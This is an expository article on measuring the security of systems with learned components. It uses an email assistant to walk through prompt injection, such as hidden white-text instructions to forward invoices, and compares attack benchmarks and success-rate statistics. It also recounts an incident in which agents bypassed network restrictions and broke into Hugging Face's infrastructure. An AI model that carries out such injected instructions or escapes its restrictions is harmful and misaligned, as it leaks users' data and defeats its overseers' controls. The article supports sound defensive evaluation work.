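# Worst-case and average-case security evaluation of systems with learned components

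## Average-case and worst-case security: the terms and an example system

Security evaluation assesses how well a system resists deliberate misuse. Evaluators assess systems with machine-learned parts in two ways. In an average-case evaluation, they measure how often the system fails on a sample of attacks or inputs. In a worst-case evaluation, they look for the most harmful result any attacker could cause, within stated limits on the attacker's knowledge and abilities. The two evaluations can produce very different results for the same system, and both can be correct.

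The difference matters because many systems whose failures have consequences now contain *learned components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Language models read email and operate software, classifiers screen those models' inputs and outputs, neural networks detect pedestrians in camera images, and some databases use a trained model to locate records.

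### Why the code does not list the failures

A reviewer of ordinary software can, at least in principle, read the rules it follows. If a mail program refuses attachments above a certain size, some line of code compares the size with a limit, and any mistake in the check is in that line. Programmers often get such rules wrong, but Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that the resulting behaviour is still largely predictable in normal use.

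The code of a neural network is short by comparison and looks much the same whether the network is good or bad. It multiplies the input by numerical weights, layer after layer, and a large language model has billions of these weights. Training adjusts them until the outputs on the training examples come close to what the developer wanted. No line of code and no single weight corresponds to "follow orders found in a forwarded message", so the developer cannot read the program to find the inputs on which it goes wrong. The developer has to run the network, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. As Rescorla points out, nobody can reliably predict the behaviour on a new input even when it closely resembles the training data, and many models give different answers to the same input at different times.

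### An email assistant

Consider an assistant with access to somebody's mailbox. It has six parts:

- a reading model, which is a language model that summarises each incoming message;
- a planning model, a second language model that takes the user's request, the summaries and some stored notes, and proposes actions such as searching the mailbox or sending a reply;
- a *guard*, meaning a separate learned classifier that screens a model's inputs, outputs or actions (here, the incoming messages and the proposed actions);
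- a long-term memory, where the planning model keeps notes on the user's contacts and preferences from one session to the next;
- a tool gateway in ordinary code, which holds the credentials for the mail account and carries out the actions;
- the user, who approves some of them.

The gateway immediately runs searches, saves drafts, and sends mail to anyone in the user's address book. It holds a message to any other address until the user approves it.

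The design is invented, but its parts are common. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count memory stores, tool interfaces, monitors and human operators as parts of a language-model system alongside the model. The assets are the private mail, the notes in memory and the power to send messages in the user's name. The attacker wants to get private mail sent to an outside address they control.

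Whether the assistant is secure depends on the *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Here the attacker wants the mail, knows how the assistant works, can send the user any number of messages, and has modest computing resources, but cannot log into the account or alter the gateway's code. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would class this attacker as an external-content adversary, someone who controls a web page, document or email that the system will later read. Their other categories include users who can only type prompts, attackers who refine their inputs over many queries, and insiders with access to logs and settings. A real attacker may move from one category to another.

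The attacker's obvious tool is *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material a language model reads to make it act for the attacker. An email might end with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any assistant that reads it to forward the month's invoices. A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to provide what it was trained or configured to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email example. The literature doesn't always separate the two terms clearly, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be one form, or one aim, of prompt injection.

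The gateway also acts as a *reference monitor* when it decides which messages to hold. A reference monitor is ordinary code that checks each requested action against a policy before the action is carried out. The check does little good if some actions can bypass it, so security engineers also ask for *complete mediation*, the property that no action can reach a protected resource without being checked. The *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several companies and universities, includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in the trusted computing base, but not the language model.

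Many existing agents do not meet that standard. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe that the model often becomes a central part of the trusted computing base. If only training keeps an agent from taking a harmful action, the guarantee holds with some probability, which changes with the inputs.

### Three quantities

Let $S$ be the system, $a$ an attack, and $A$ the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Let $H(S,a)$ be the harm caused by using $a$ against $S$. In the simplest case, $H(S,a)$ is 1 if private mail leaks and 0 otherwise.

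The average failure rate is

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\,[\,H(S,a)\,].$$

$p$ is the probability that an attack drawn at random from a distribution $D$ over $A$ succeeds. Testers estimate it by running a number of attacks and dividing the successes by the total. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of language-model agents, defines its attack success rate this way, as a fraction of evaluation episodes. The result depends on $D$ as well as $S$, so a different distribution of attacks can give a different $p$ for the same system.

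The maximum harm over all allowed attacks is

$$W = \max_{a \in A} H(S,a).$$

$W$ does not depend on a distribution, and a single working attack is enough to make it equal to 1. A search that finds no attack is weaker evidence, because the search may have been poor. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, so researchers run the strongest attacks they can against the defended model and treat the measured robustness as an upper bound on the true figure. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) had already argued that a score against a fixed adversary is relevant only to the extent that the adversary would find a failure if one existed. Researchers are therefore interested in *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs or adjusts for the particular defence.

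The third quantity is the maximum harm when the attacker chooses the output of one component, $i$:

$$W_i = \max_{a \in A}\ \max_{g}\ H(S_{i \leftarrow g},\, a).$$

Here $S_{i \leftarrow g}$ is the system with the output of component $i$ replaced by $g$, which can be anything the component is able to emit, while the other components work as before. For the reading model, this means assuming that the attacker writes every summary. The formula applies however the attacker gained this control, such as through prompt injection or tampered training data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the language model this way, with no assumptions about its behaviour or its resistance to manipulation. A component treated this way is a *compromised component*.

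With harm scored as 0 or 1, the three stand in a fixed order:

$$p \le W \le W_i.$$

An average cannot exceed the maximum, so $p \le W$. An attacker who controls component $i$ could always let it produce its normal output, so $W \le W_i$. If $W_i$ is zero, $W$ and $p$ are therefore zero as well. But $W$ and $p$ can be zero when $W_i$ is not, and a tiny $p$ sets no upper limit on $W$ or $W_i$. $W_i$ also shows whether a guarantee depends on trusting component $i$. If replacing a component's output breaks a guarantee, that component belongs to the guarantee's trusted computing base, whatever the design documents call it.

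Some measures lie between the average case and the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) counts an input as a failure only if more than a share $\rho$ of its slightly altered versions go wrong. Setting $\rho$ close to zero gives something near the worst case, and raising it moves the measure towards the average. This is sensible for random noise but risky for an attacker, who can search for the small share of altered inputs that the measure allows to go wrong.

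### One input in ten thousand

Suppose the assistant discloses private mail on 1 message in 10,000 and, for simplicity, that it always treats the same message the same way. Then $p$ is 0.0001 and $W$ is 1.

A user who gets 50 messages a day, none of them malicious and all much like those in the test sample, can expect one accidental disclosure in about 200 days. A company with 10,000 such users can expect 50 a day. The number of accidents is roughly $p$ times the number of messages, so halving $p$ halves the accidents. The average is the right measure for accidents, provided that real use resembles the test.

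An attacker chooses messages rather than drawing them from $D$. With a copy of the assistant to experiment on, the attacker can try messages until one works, which takes 10,000 tries on average by blind guessing. The attacker then sends that message, and it works every time on every user with the same assistant in the same state. Halving $p$ would double the average number of tries but would not change the result. Rarer failures do take more work to find, which may matter under a threat model that limits the attacker's effort tightly enough, but what an attack can finally achieve depends on $W$. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about a reference monitor built from a learned model, which might correctly refuse unauthorised access 99% of the time but leave an attacker the remaining 1% to use.

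A trained network can have failures that are very rare and yet easy to find. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to tell apart two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. The researchers then started from a random point, moved along the sphere step by step in whichever direction increased the network's loss (its measure of error), and found misclassified points. The nearest error was on average only 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

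They also proved a bound that holds for any model on this task. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error can be at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 500 dimensions this comes to 3.72 divided by 22.4, or about 0.17. However a model arranges its errors, most points have one close by.

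Training to reduce the average loss can even increase the worst-case loss. Gilmer and colleagues started a second, simpler network from a setting with no errors and trained it further. The average loss fell, the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the search was finding errors again. The spheres are a toy problem. With fewer than 100 dimensions the search found no errors, and the simpler network learned the task perfectly when given an unlimited supply of fresh examples. A gap between the average and the worst case is therefore not inevitable, but the experiment shows that 20 million error-free test results do not rule one out.

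Go-playing programs show the gap between average-case and worst-case performance in systems that people use. Strong average play should be especially likely to carry over to the worst case here, because the programs play far better than any human and Go is a contest. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes trained adversaries that beat such programs using only legal moves, without playing Go well. Human experts could copy the strategy and win consistently. Further training against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three kinds of defence, and each defended program still lost to attacks of the same general type.

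People commonly assign failures on non-malicious input to AI safety and failures on malicious input to AI security, although Rescorla calls the line between them somewhat blurry. A 2026 incident recounted in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* blurred it further. OpenAI was running agents in internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off. The agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for software packages and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them, but a failure rate measured on ordinary use would still have been a poor guide, because the agents were trying out routes to a goal much as an intruder does. The difference between an accident and an attack is whether something is searching for the failures, and the searcher need not be a malicious person.

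### Two habits of measurement

Security engineers have long reasoned from the worst case. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system's tables, codebooks and machines must not need to be secret and may fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key stays secret, and the third requirement is that the correspondents can change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs reasoned that even without treason by any clerk, a secret known to too many people could come out at every engagement.

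*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) brought the idea into computing, and its principles include open design and complete mediation. The email assistant poses very nearly the same problem as *confinement*, which the paper's glossary defines as letting a borrowed program access data while ensuring that it cannot release the data.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to learned models. A defender should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, though some limited information may remain secret. A model's weights may not be suitable as that secret. Replacing a key makes the old one useless to a thief, but an attack trained against one model can also work against others. The Go adversaries, for example, also beat programs they had never trained against.

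Machine learning researchers have traditionally used average-case evaluation. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) places classical supervised learning at the average-case end of the range, where examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Researchers train a model on some of the examples and score it on the rest. This is reasonable for a task like reading handwritten postcodes, since nobody chooses the envelopes to make the model fail.

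The same habit appears in security research on language-model agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) finds that attack success rate is the most common metric in the work it reviews, and that related metrics count different events. One records whether a malicious note enters an agent's memory, whether or not the agent acts on it. Another counts an attack as successful if any of several reworded prompts works.

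## What a success rate over a fixed set of attacks can show

To measure an attack success rate, evaluators choose scenarios, collect attacks, run them against the system, judge which ones succeeded, and divide the successes by the total. The rate depends on their choices at every step. AgentDojo and b3, two benchmarks for language-model agents, differ considerably in these choices.

### AgentDojo: whole tasks in simulated applications

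*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four applications: an office workspace with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code from the inbox to an outside address. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same application. The workspace's 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals make 240 pairs, and the four applications together have 629.

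In each test, the agent works on a user's task, and some of the text its tools return contains a prompt injection. The main attack is a short message that claims to be from the user and asks the model to do the attacker's task first. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated application to check whether, for example, the agent sent a particular email. The designers chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The designers also record how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

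The models in the original tests are now old, but the results show how much the success rate depends on the set-up. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of pairs. The rate was 92% in the Slack application, where the attacker controls much of the text the agent reads, and 0% for a travel goal that required booking an expensive hotel and emailing out personal data. Three other wordings of the attack succeeded in 4% to 6% of pairs. Addressing GPT-4o as "Claude" in the message cut the rate from 45.8% to 23.7%.

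A low rate can also have causes other than resistance to attack. Command R+ had a rate under 1%, but it completed only a quarter of the user tasks when not under attack, and a model that weak often fails at the attacker's task too. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a rate of zero for the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 under AgentDojo's default instructions. In those runs, the model often put off financial actions because the request left out details. The researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification before they could test their defence properly.

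Benchmarks also change. The version of AgentDojo that *SecOPD* (2026) uses has 949 pairs. All the new pairs are in the workspace, whose share has grown from 38% to 59%, so a model's overall rate can change even if its behaviour in every application stays the same. Some test cases are also faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill that the injected text has overwritten, so the agent fails the user's task however well it resists the attack.

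### b3: one step at a time

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compares the language models inside agents rather than whole agents. It therefore tests a single call to the model at the moment an attack reaches it, which it calls a *threat snapshot*. A snapshot includes everything the model would have in its input at that point, where the attack is inserted, and a rule for scoring the output from 0 to 1. In one snapshot, a legal assistant has just retrieved a public court filing in which an attacker has hidden instructions to email protected witness information to an outside address. The score depends on how closely the assistant's email matches the recipient and text the attacker wanted.

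The benchmark has ten applications, each at three levels of defence: basic instructions, stricter instructions, and basic instructions plus a check by the same model. The attacks came from an online game in which 947 people tried to break the applications, which ran on seven models. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and 10,935 of them, or 5.6%, scored above the game's threshold for success. The researchers reran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept 210 of the strongest, 21 for each application.

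To score a model, they run each application's 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each, which gives 3,150 outputs. The vulnerability score is the average:

$$V = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\ \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a \in A_t}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k(a,t).$$

The evaluation runs 21 attacks against each of 30 snapshots, repeats each attack five times and scores every repetition. The 210 chosen attacks averaged 0.56 across models. The researchers removed the strongest attacks from the public dataset, and those that remained averaged 0.18. The choice of attacks alone can therefore change the average score about threefold.

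The ranking of models was more stable than their scores. Ranking them by only the most successful attack on each snapshot gave a similar order to using the average. The order changed more when a language model rewrote the attacks for new applications and then back again, with a rank correlation of 0.57. Among 34 models, letting a model reason before it answered generally made it more secure, except for the smallest models. Size made little difference. Models with secret weights did better than models with public weights, although Bazinska and colleagues warn that the commercial services may include extra filters.

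A snapshot leaves out the software around the model. If evaluators took a snapshot of the email assistant's planning model, they would count a proposed message to the attacker's address as a success, even though the gateway would hold that message for approval. The score also wouldn't reflect how likely the malicious email is to get past the guard.

The two benchmarks also seem to disagree about whether more capable models are more secure. On AgentDojo in 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, while on b3 newer and more capable models were generally more secure. Both results can be right, because carrying out an attacker's goal in AgentDojo can take up to twenty steps and weak models make mistakes along the way, whereas an attack on a b3 snapshot needs only one bad output to succeed. The models are also from different years, and developers may have trained the later ones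 to resist injections.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. Comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its probability accurately. In practice, both evaluations need the same attacker goals, attack budget and unit of counting, and a judge that makes the same errors in each.

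One of their examples is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. The established method, which uses a 500-step search to find a string of characters to add to each harmful request, had a success rate of 0.31. The new method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the randomness of the output, had a success rate of 0.89. But the experimenters took one response per request for the established method and 392 for the new one, and counted the new method as successful if the most promising of the 392 was harmful. A request with a 1% chance of success on one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The first rate measures success with one response and the second measures success with the most promising of 392, so they don't show which method is better.

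The judge can distort a comparison even when both sides use the same one. Suppose the true success rate is $p$, the judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes, and it wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$t\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge has $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the first system, which gives a measured rate of 0.46, and $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$ on the second, which gives 0.60. The second system looks clearly less safe, although the two are equally safe.

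Different judges can give very different success rates. In an experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the answers and 42% when the researchers read them informally.

The attacker goals may not represent what evaluators want to measure either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests and found some that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such requests gets a high "attack" success rate without doing anything wrong.

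Studies that use the same benchmark differ in what they count as a success. *Render Before Reading* counts a pair in AgentDojo as a success if any of several attack messages works, which gives a higher rate than using one message. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents on several benchmarks, keeps the success rates separate because the benchmarks define success differently.

### What zero failures in 520 trials means

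Suppose a system passes every test. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the $n$ tests are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

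If a system passes all *n* independent tests, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate at about 3/*n*. For 520 tests, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, the bound is 0.58%. The exact calculation gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A true failure rate above the exact bound would produce at least one failure in 520 tests more than 95% of the time.

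A clean run of 520 ordinary messages is useful evidence, but it may not be reassuring, because it doesn't rule out a failure rate of 0.57%. At that rate, the company in the earlier example, whose 10,000 users each get 50 messages a day, would have roughly 2,900 disclosures a day.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The paper has a single author, at the research arm of a security company, and by its own account the mathematics is elementary. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the failure rate is some worrying value $p_u$, or it is a lower, acceptable value $p_s = r\,p_u$. The ratio $r$ is 0.5 in most of the examples, so the question is whether the rate is $p_u$ or half of that. After $n$ clean trials, the evaluator multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by the likelihood ratio

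$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

A value of $\Lambda$ near 1 means the evaluator has learned almost nothing from the result. With 520 trials and a worrying rate of 1 in 100, $\Lambda$ is about 0.07, so a clean result makes the worrying hypothesis nearly 14 times less likely relative to the other hypothesis. At a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, $\Lambda$ is 0.77, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.97. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

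The table gives the number of independent, failure-free trials that Kaur calculates for each claim. Each column corresponds to one value of the worrying rate, and $r$ is 0.5 wherever the claim compares two rates.

| Claim after a clean result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has some 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
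| The odds of the worrying rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The stakes determine how far the odds that a system is unsafe need to fall. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the evaluator starts with even odds, the odds have to fall a hundredfold. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for every claim in the first column but not enough for a hundredfold fall in any other column.

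### The rate below which testing cannot help

The number of trials needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so any limit on the number of trials also limits how rare a failure a clean result can say much about. Let $N$ be the largest affordable number of trials and $\tau$ the value that $\Lambda$ must reach. For small rates, $\ln \Lambda$ is about $-n\,p_u(1-r)$. Setting $n = N$ and $\Lambda = \tau$ gives the boundary

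$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

With a budget of 100,000 trials, and a requirement that a clean result only halve the evaluator's odds, the boundary is a failure rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, a clean result from any benchmark within the budget barely changes the odds. Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest change in the odds that one result can produce within a budget. For failures this rare, Kaur argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

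Kaur's theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budget, and a budget ten times larger would lower the boundary tenfold. The choice of $r$ matters less, since comparing the worrying rate with zero instead of half would only move the boundary by a factor of two. A stricter judge that also counts borderline outputs raises the measured rate, which can bring a category of harm back above the boundary. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category lies below it, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

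Kaur's paper also defends benchmarks by pointing out that, for common failures, a clean result can carry more evidence than a single observed failure. But a single failure can also be evidence for a low failure rate. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, an evaluator expects about five failures in 520 trials, or between two and three if the rate is half that. One failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it favors the lower one. In a worst-case evaluation, one reproducible failure still settles whether the system can fail.

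Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more data than setting an upper bound on the rate for one. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,700 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight suites has that many prompts.

### Related prompts count for less

All of these figures assume independent trials. Benchmark designers often write a few templates and then produce many variations on each, so a model that resists one variation will probably resist the others. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If prompts come in groups of average size $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, the effective number of trials is

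$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound near 2% instead of 0.57%. This bound is a rough guide because $n_{\text{eff}}$ isn't a real count of trials, so Kaur recommends a statistical model of the grouping for the final interval.

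AgentDojo's 629 pairs combine 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, so their results are unlikely to be independent. Debenedetti and colleagues report a margin of error of ±3.9 percentage points for GPT-4o, which is what the standard formula gives for 629 independent trials. But each attacker goal appears in about 23 pairs on average. If results for the same goal had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about ±7 points, and the gap between the easiest and hardest goals suggests that the correlation isn't small.

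Some newer studies account for this. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, estimates its margins of error by resampling whole cases, because several queries belong to the same case. The margins in b3 come from resampling repeated runs of the same 210 attacks, so they include how much a model's output varies on those attacks but not how much the score would change with a different 210.

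Most published results don't contain enough information for a reader to make these corrections. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the exact number of trials and failures, what counts as one trial, how many responses the testers drew per prompt, the correlation within groups, and the strongest claim the numbers support. Testers already have nearly all of this information. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

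### Attackers do not draw at random

Better statistics can correct for grouped prompts, but not for an attacker who chooses the input. The upper bound applies to the distribution the test inputs came from, and an attacker who has found one message that works on the email assistant can send it every time. As Kaur notes, a clean test result places no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption connecting the test inputs to those the system will receive.

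Attackers also break the assumption of independence, since they learn from each attempt. Kaur counts 100 messages from an expert who adjusts each one in light of the last reply as a single trial. To run a second trial, a tester has to start afresh with a different operator or random seed. A single trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that such a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the system is unsafe rather than acceptable by a factor of nine. For a failure with a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester using a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same reduction. To measure the 90% figure in practice, a tester would need a reference system known to be unsafe.

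*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, shows that a defence can stop a fixed attack and still let some new ones through. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, with no defence, and 0.0% of the time once a guard was added. The generated attacks still succeeded against the guarded model 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% in the banking application. The guard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss that the attack success rate doesn't measure.

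Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, so they designed AgentDojo to let other researchers add new attacks.

### What fixed benchmarks are good for

Fixed benchmarks are cheap to run. The original AgentDojo run on GPT-4o cost about $35 for all 629 pairs, so a developer could afford to repeat it after every change to an agent. Because the inputs stay the same, a sudden rise in the attack success rate probably means the change has broken something. Human testers looking for new attacks cost far more, and two teams of them may try different things.

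Success rates over a fixed set of attacks can also reveal common failures. If the email assistant leaked mail on 1 message in 100, about 300 independent test messages would expose the leak 95% of the time. A high success rate is informative even when the attacks are weak, because an attacker can do at least as well as a public list of old attacks. Regardless of the exact margin of error, the 47.7% success rate against GPT-4o was strong evidence that nobody should have given it unsupervised access to a mailbox containing messages from strangers.

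A benchmark can also help explain a defence's remaining failures. In one of AgentDojo's defences, the agent chooses its tools before it reads any untrusted text and cannot use others afterwards. This reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The defence works when the user's task only requires reading and the attacker's requires sending, but in 17% of the test cases the tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack too. Similarly, an assistant that has to send email to do its job keeps a tool that an attacker could use.

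## How repeated attempts change the success rate

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. Suppose each attempt has the same probability $p$ of succeeding, and the result of one has no effect on the others. As in the rule of three, the probability that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. Early attempts each add about one percentage point. Later ones add less, because they only matter if every earlier attempt failed.

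### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Published results allow a test of the formula. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and measured how often prompt injections succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The results are in the model's *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Gray Swan used attacks that people had written for a public competition, choosing ones that had worked on several models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes the competition, had found that most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attacks.

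Prompt injection attacks on Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63% at 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With $p = 0.047$, the formula for $k$ independent attempts, $1 - (1 - p)^k$, predicts 38% at 10 attempts, which is slightly too high, and 99% at 100, which is far too high.

The formula fails because 4.7% is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Some fall quickly, and further attempts on those achieve nothing new. Others resist every attack in the pool. Suppose a share $w$ of the scenarios falls with probability $q$ on each attempt, and the rest never fall. The average success rate is then

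$$\bar P_k = w\,[\,1-(1-q)^k\,].$$

With $w$ set to 63% and $q$ to 7.46%, one attempt at each scenario would break 4.7% of them, 10 attempts would break 34.0%, and 100 attempts would break 63.0%. The published figures for one and 100 attempts are used to choose $w$ and $q$, so only the figure for 10 attempts tests the model.

Difficulty probably doesn't come in just two grades. A smoother alternative, the *beta-binomial model*, lets the success probability vary between scenarios according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average becomes

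$$\bar P_k = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Values of about 1.16 for $\alpha$ and 23.4 for $\beta$ match the published rates at 1 and 10 attempts, but then predict 85% at 100. The smooth curve has too few scenarios with a success probability at or very near zero.

Differences between scenarios can only lower the average success rate relative to the formula's prediction, whatever the distribution. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore gives an upper bound for an attacker who doesn't learn between attempts.

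The Decoder doesn't specify which of Anthropic's two charts the 63% comes from. One covers indirect attacks (those hidden in material the agent reads), and the other also includes direct attacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports an attack success rate of only 16.5% against Opus 4.5 after 100 indirect attacks, following corrections to the grading. Although the three figures illustrate well how a success rate grows, they are a poor estimate of how weak the model was.

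### Rerunning an attack and writing a new one

An "attempt" can mean running the same attack again, since a language model may answer differently each time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested this in January 2025. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, it describes using AgentDojo on agents built with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs in the benchmark and extending it, and added attacker goals such as running a malicious program, copying all of a user's cloud files and sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agents often carried these out.

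CAISI then looked at five goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each, and it rose to 80% when the staff tried each attack 25 times. Under the formula, a uniform 57% would have become practically 100%, so here too some goals must have been much harder than others, and the rates for individual goals did vary widely in CAISI's results. The goals also differed in how much harm they would cause. The malicious program was an easy goal and a dangerous one. Stealing a large amount of data had a low success rate but would have been far more serious than sending a harmless email.

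New attacks raised the success rate much more than repetition did. The staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute wrote attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and held out others for testing. On the held-out tasks, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three applications, which they weren't designed for.

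The number of attempts depends on what evaluators count, even when they agree on the attacks. In a later competition, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted every different attack that a participant tried on a model as an attempt, whether or not the participant submitted it for judging. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, a success rate of 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The success rate per attempt for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once.

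Participants in that competition could see the whole conversation that preceded their attack, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in real use.

### Later Claude models

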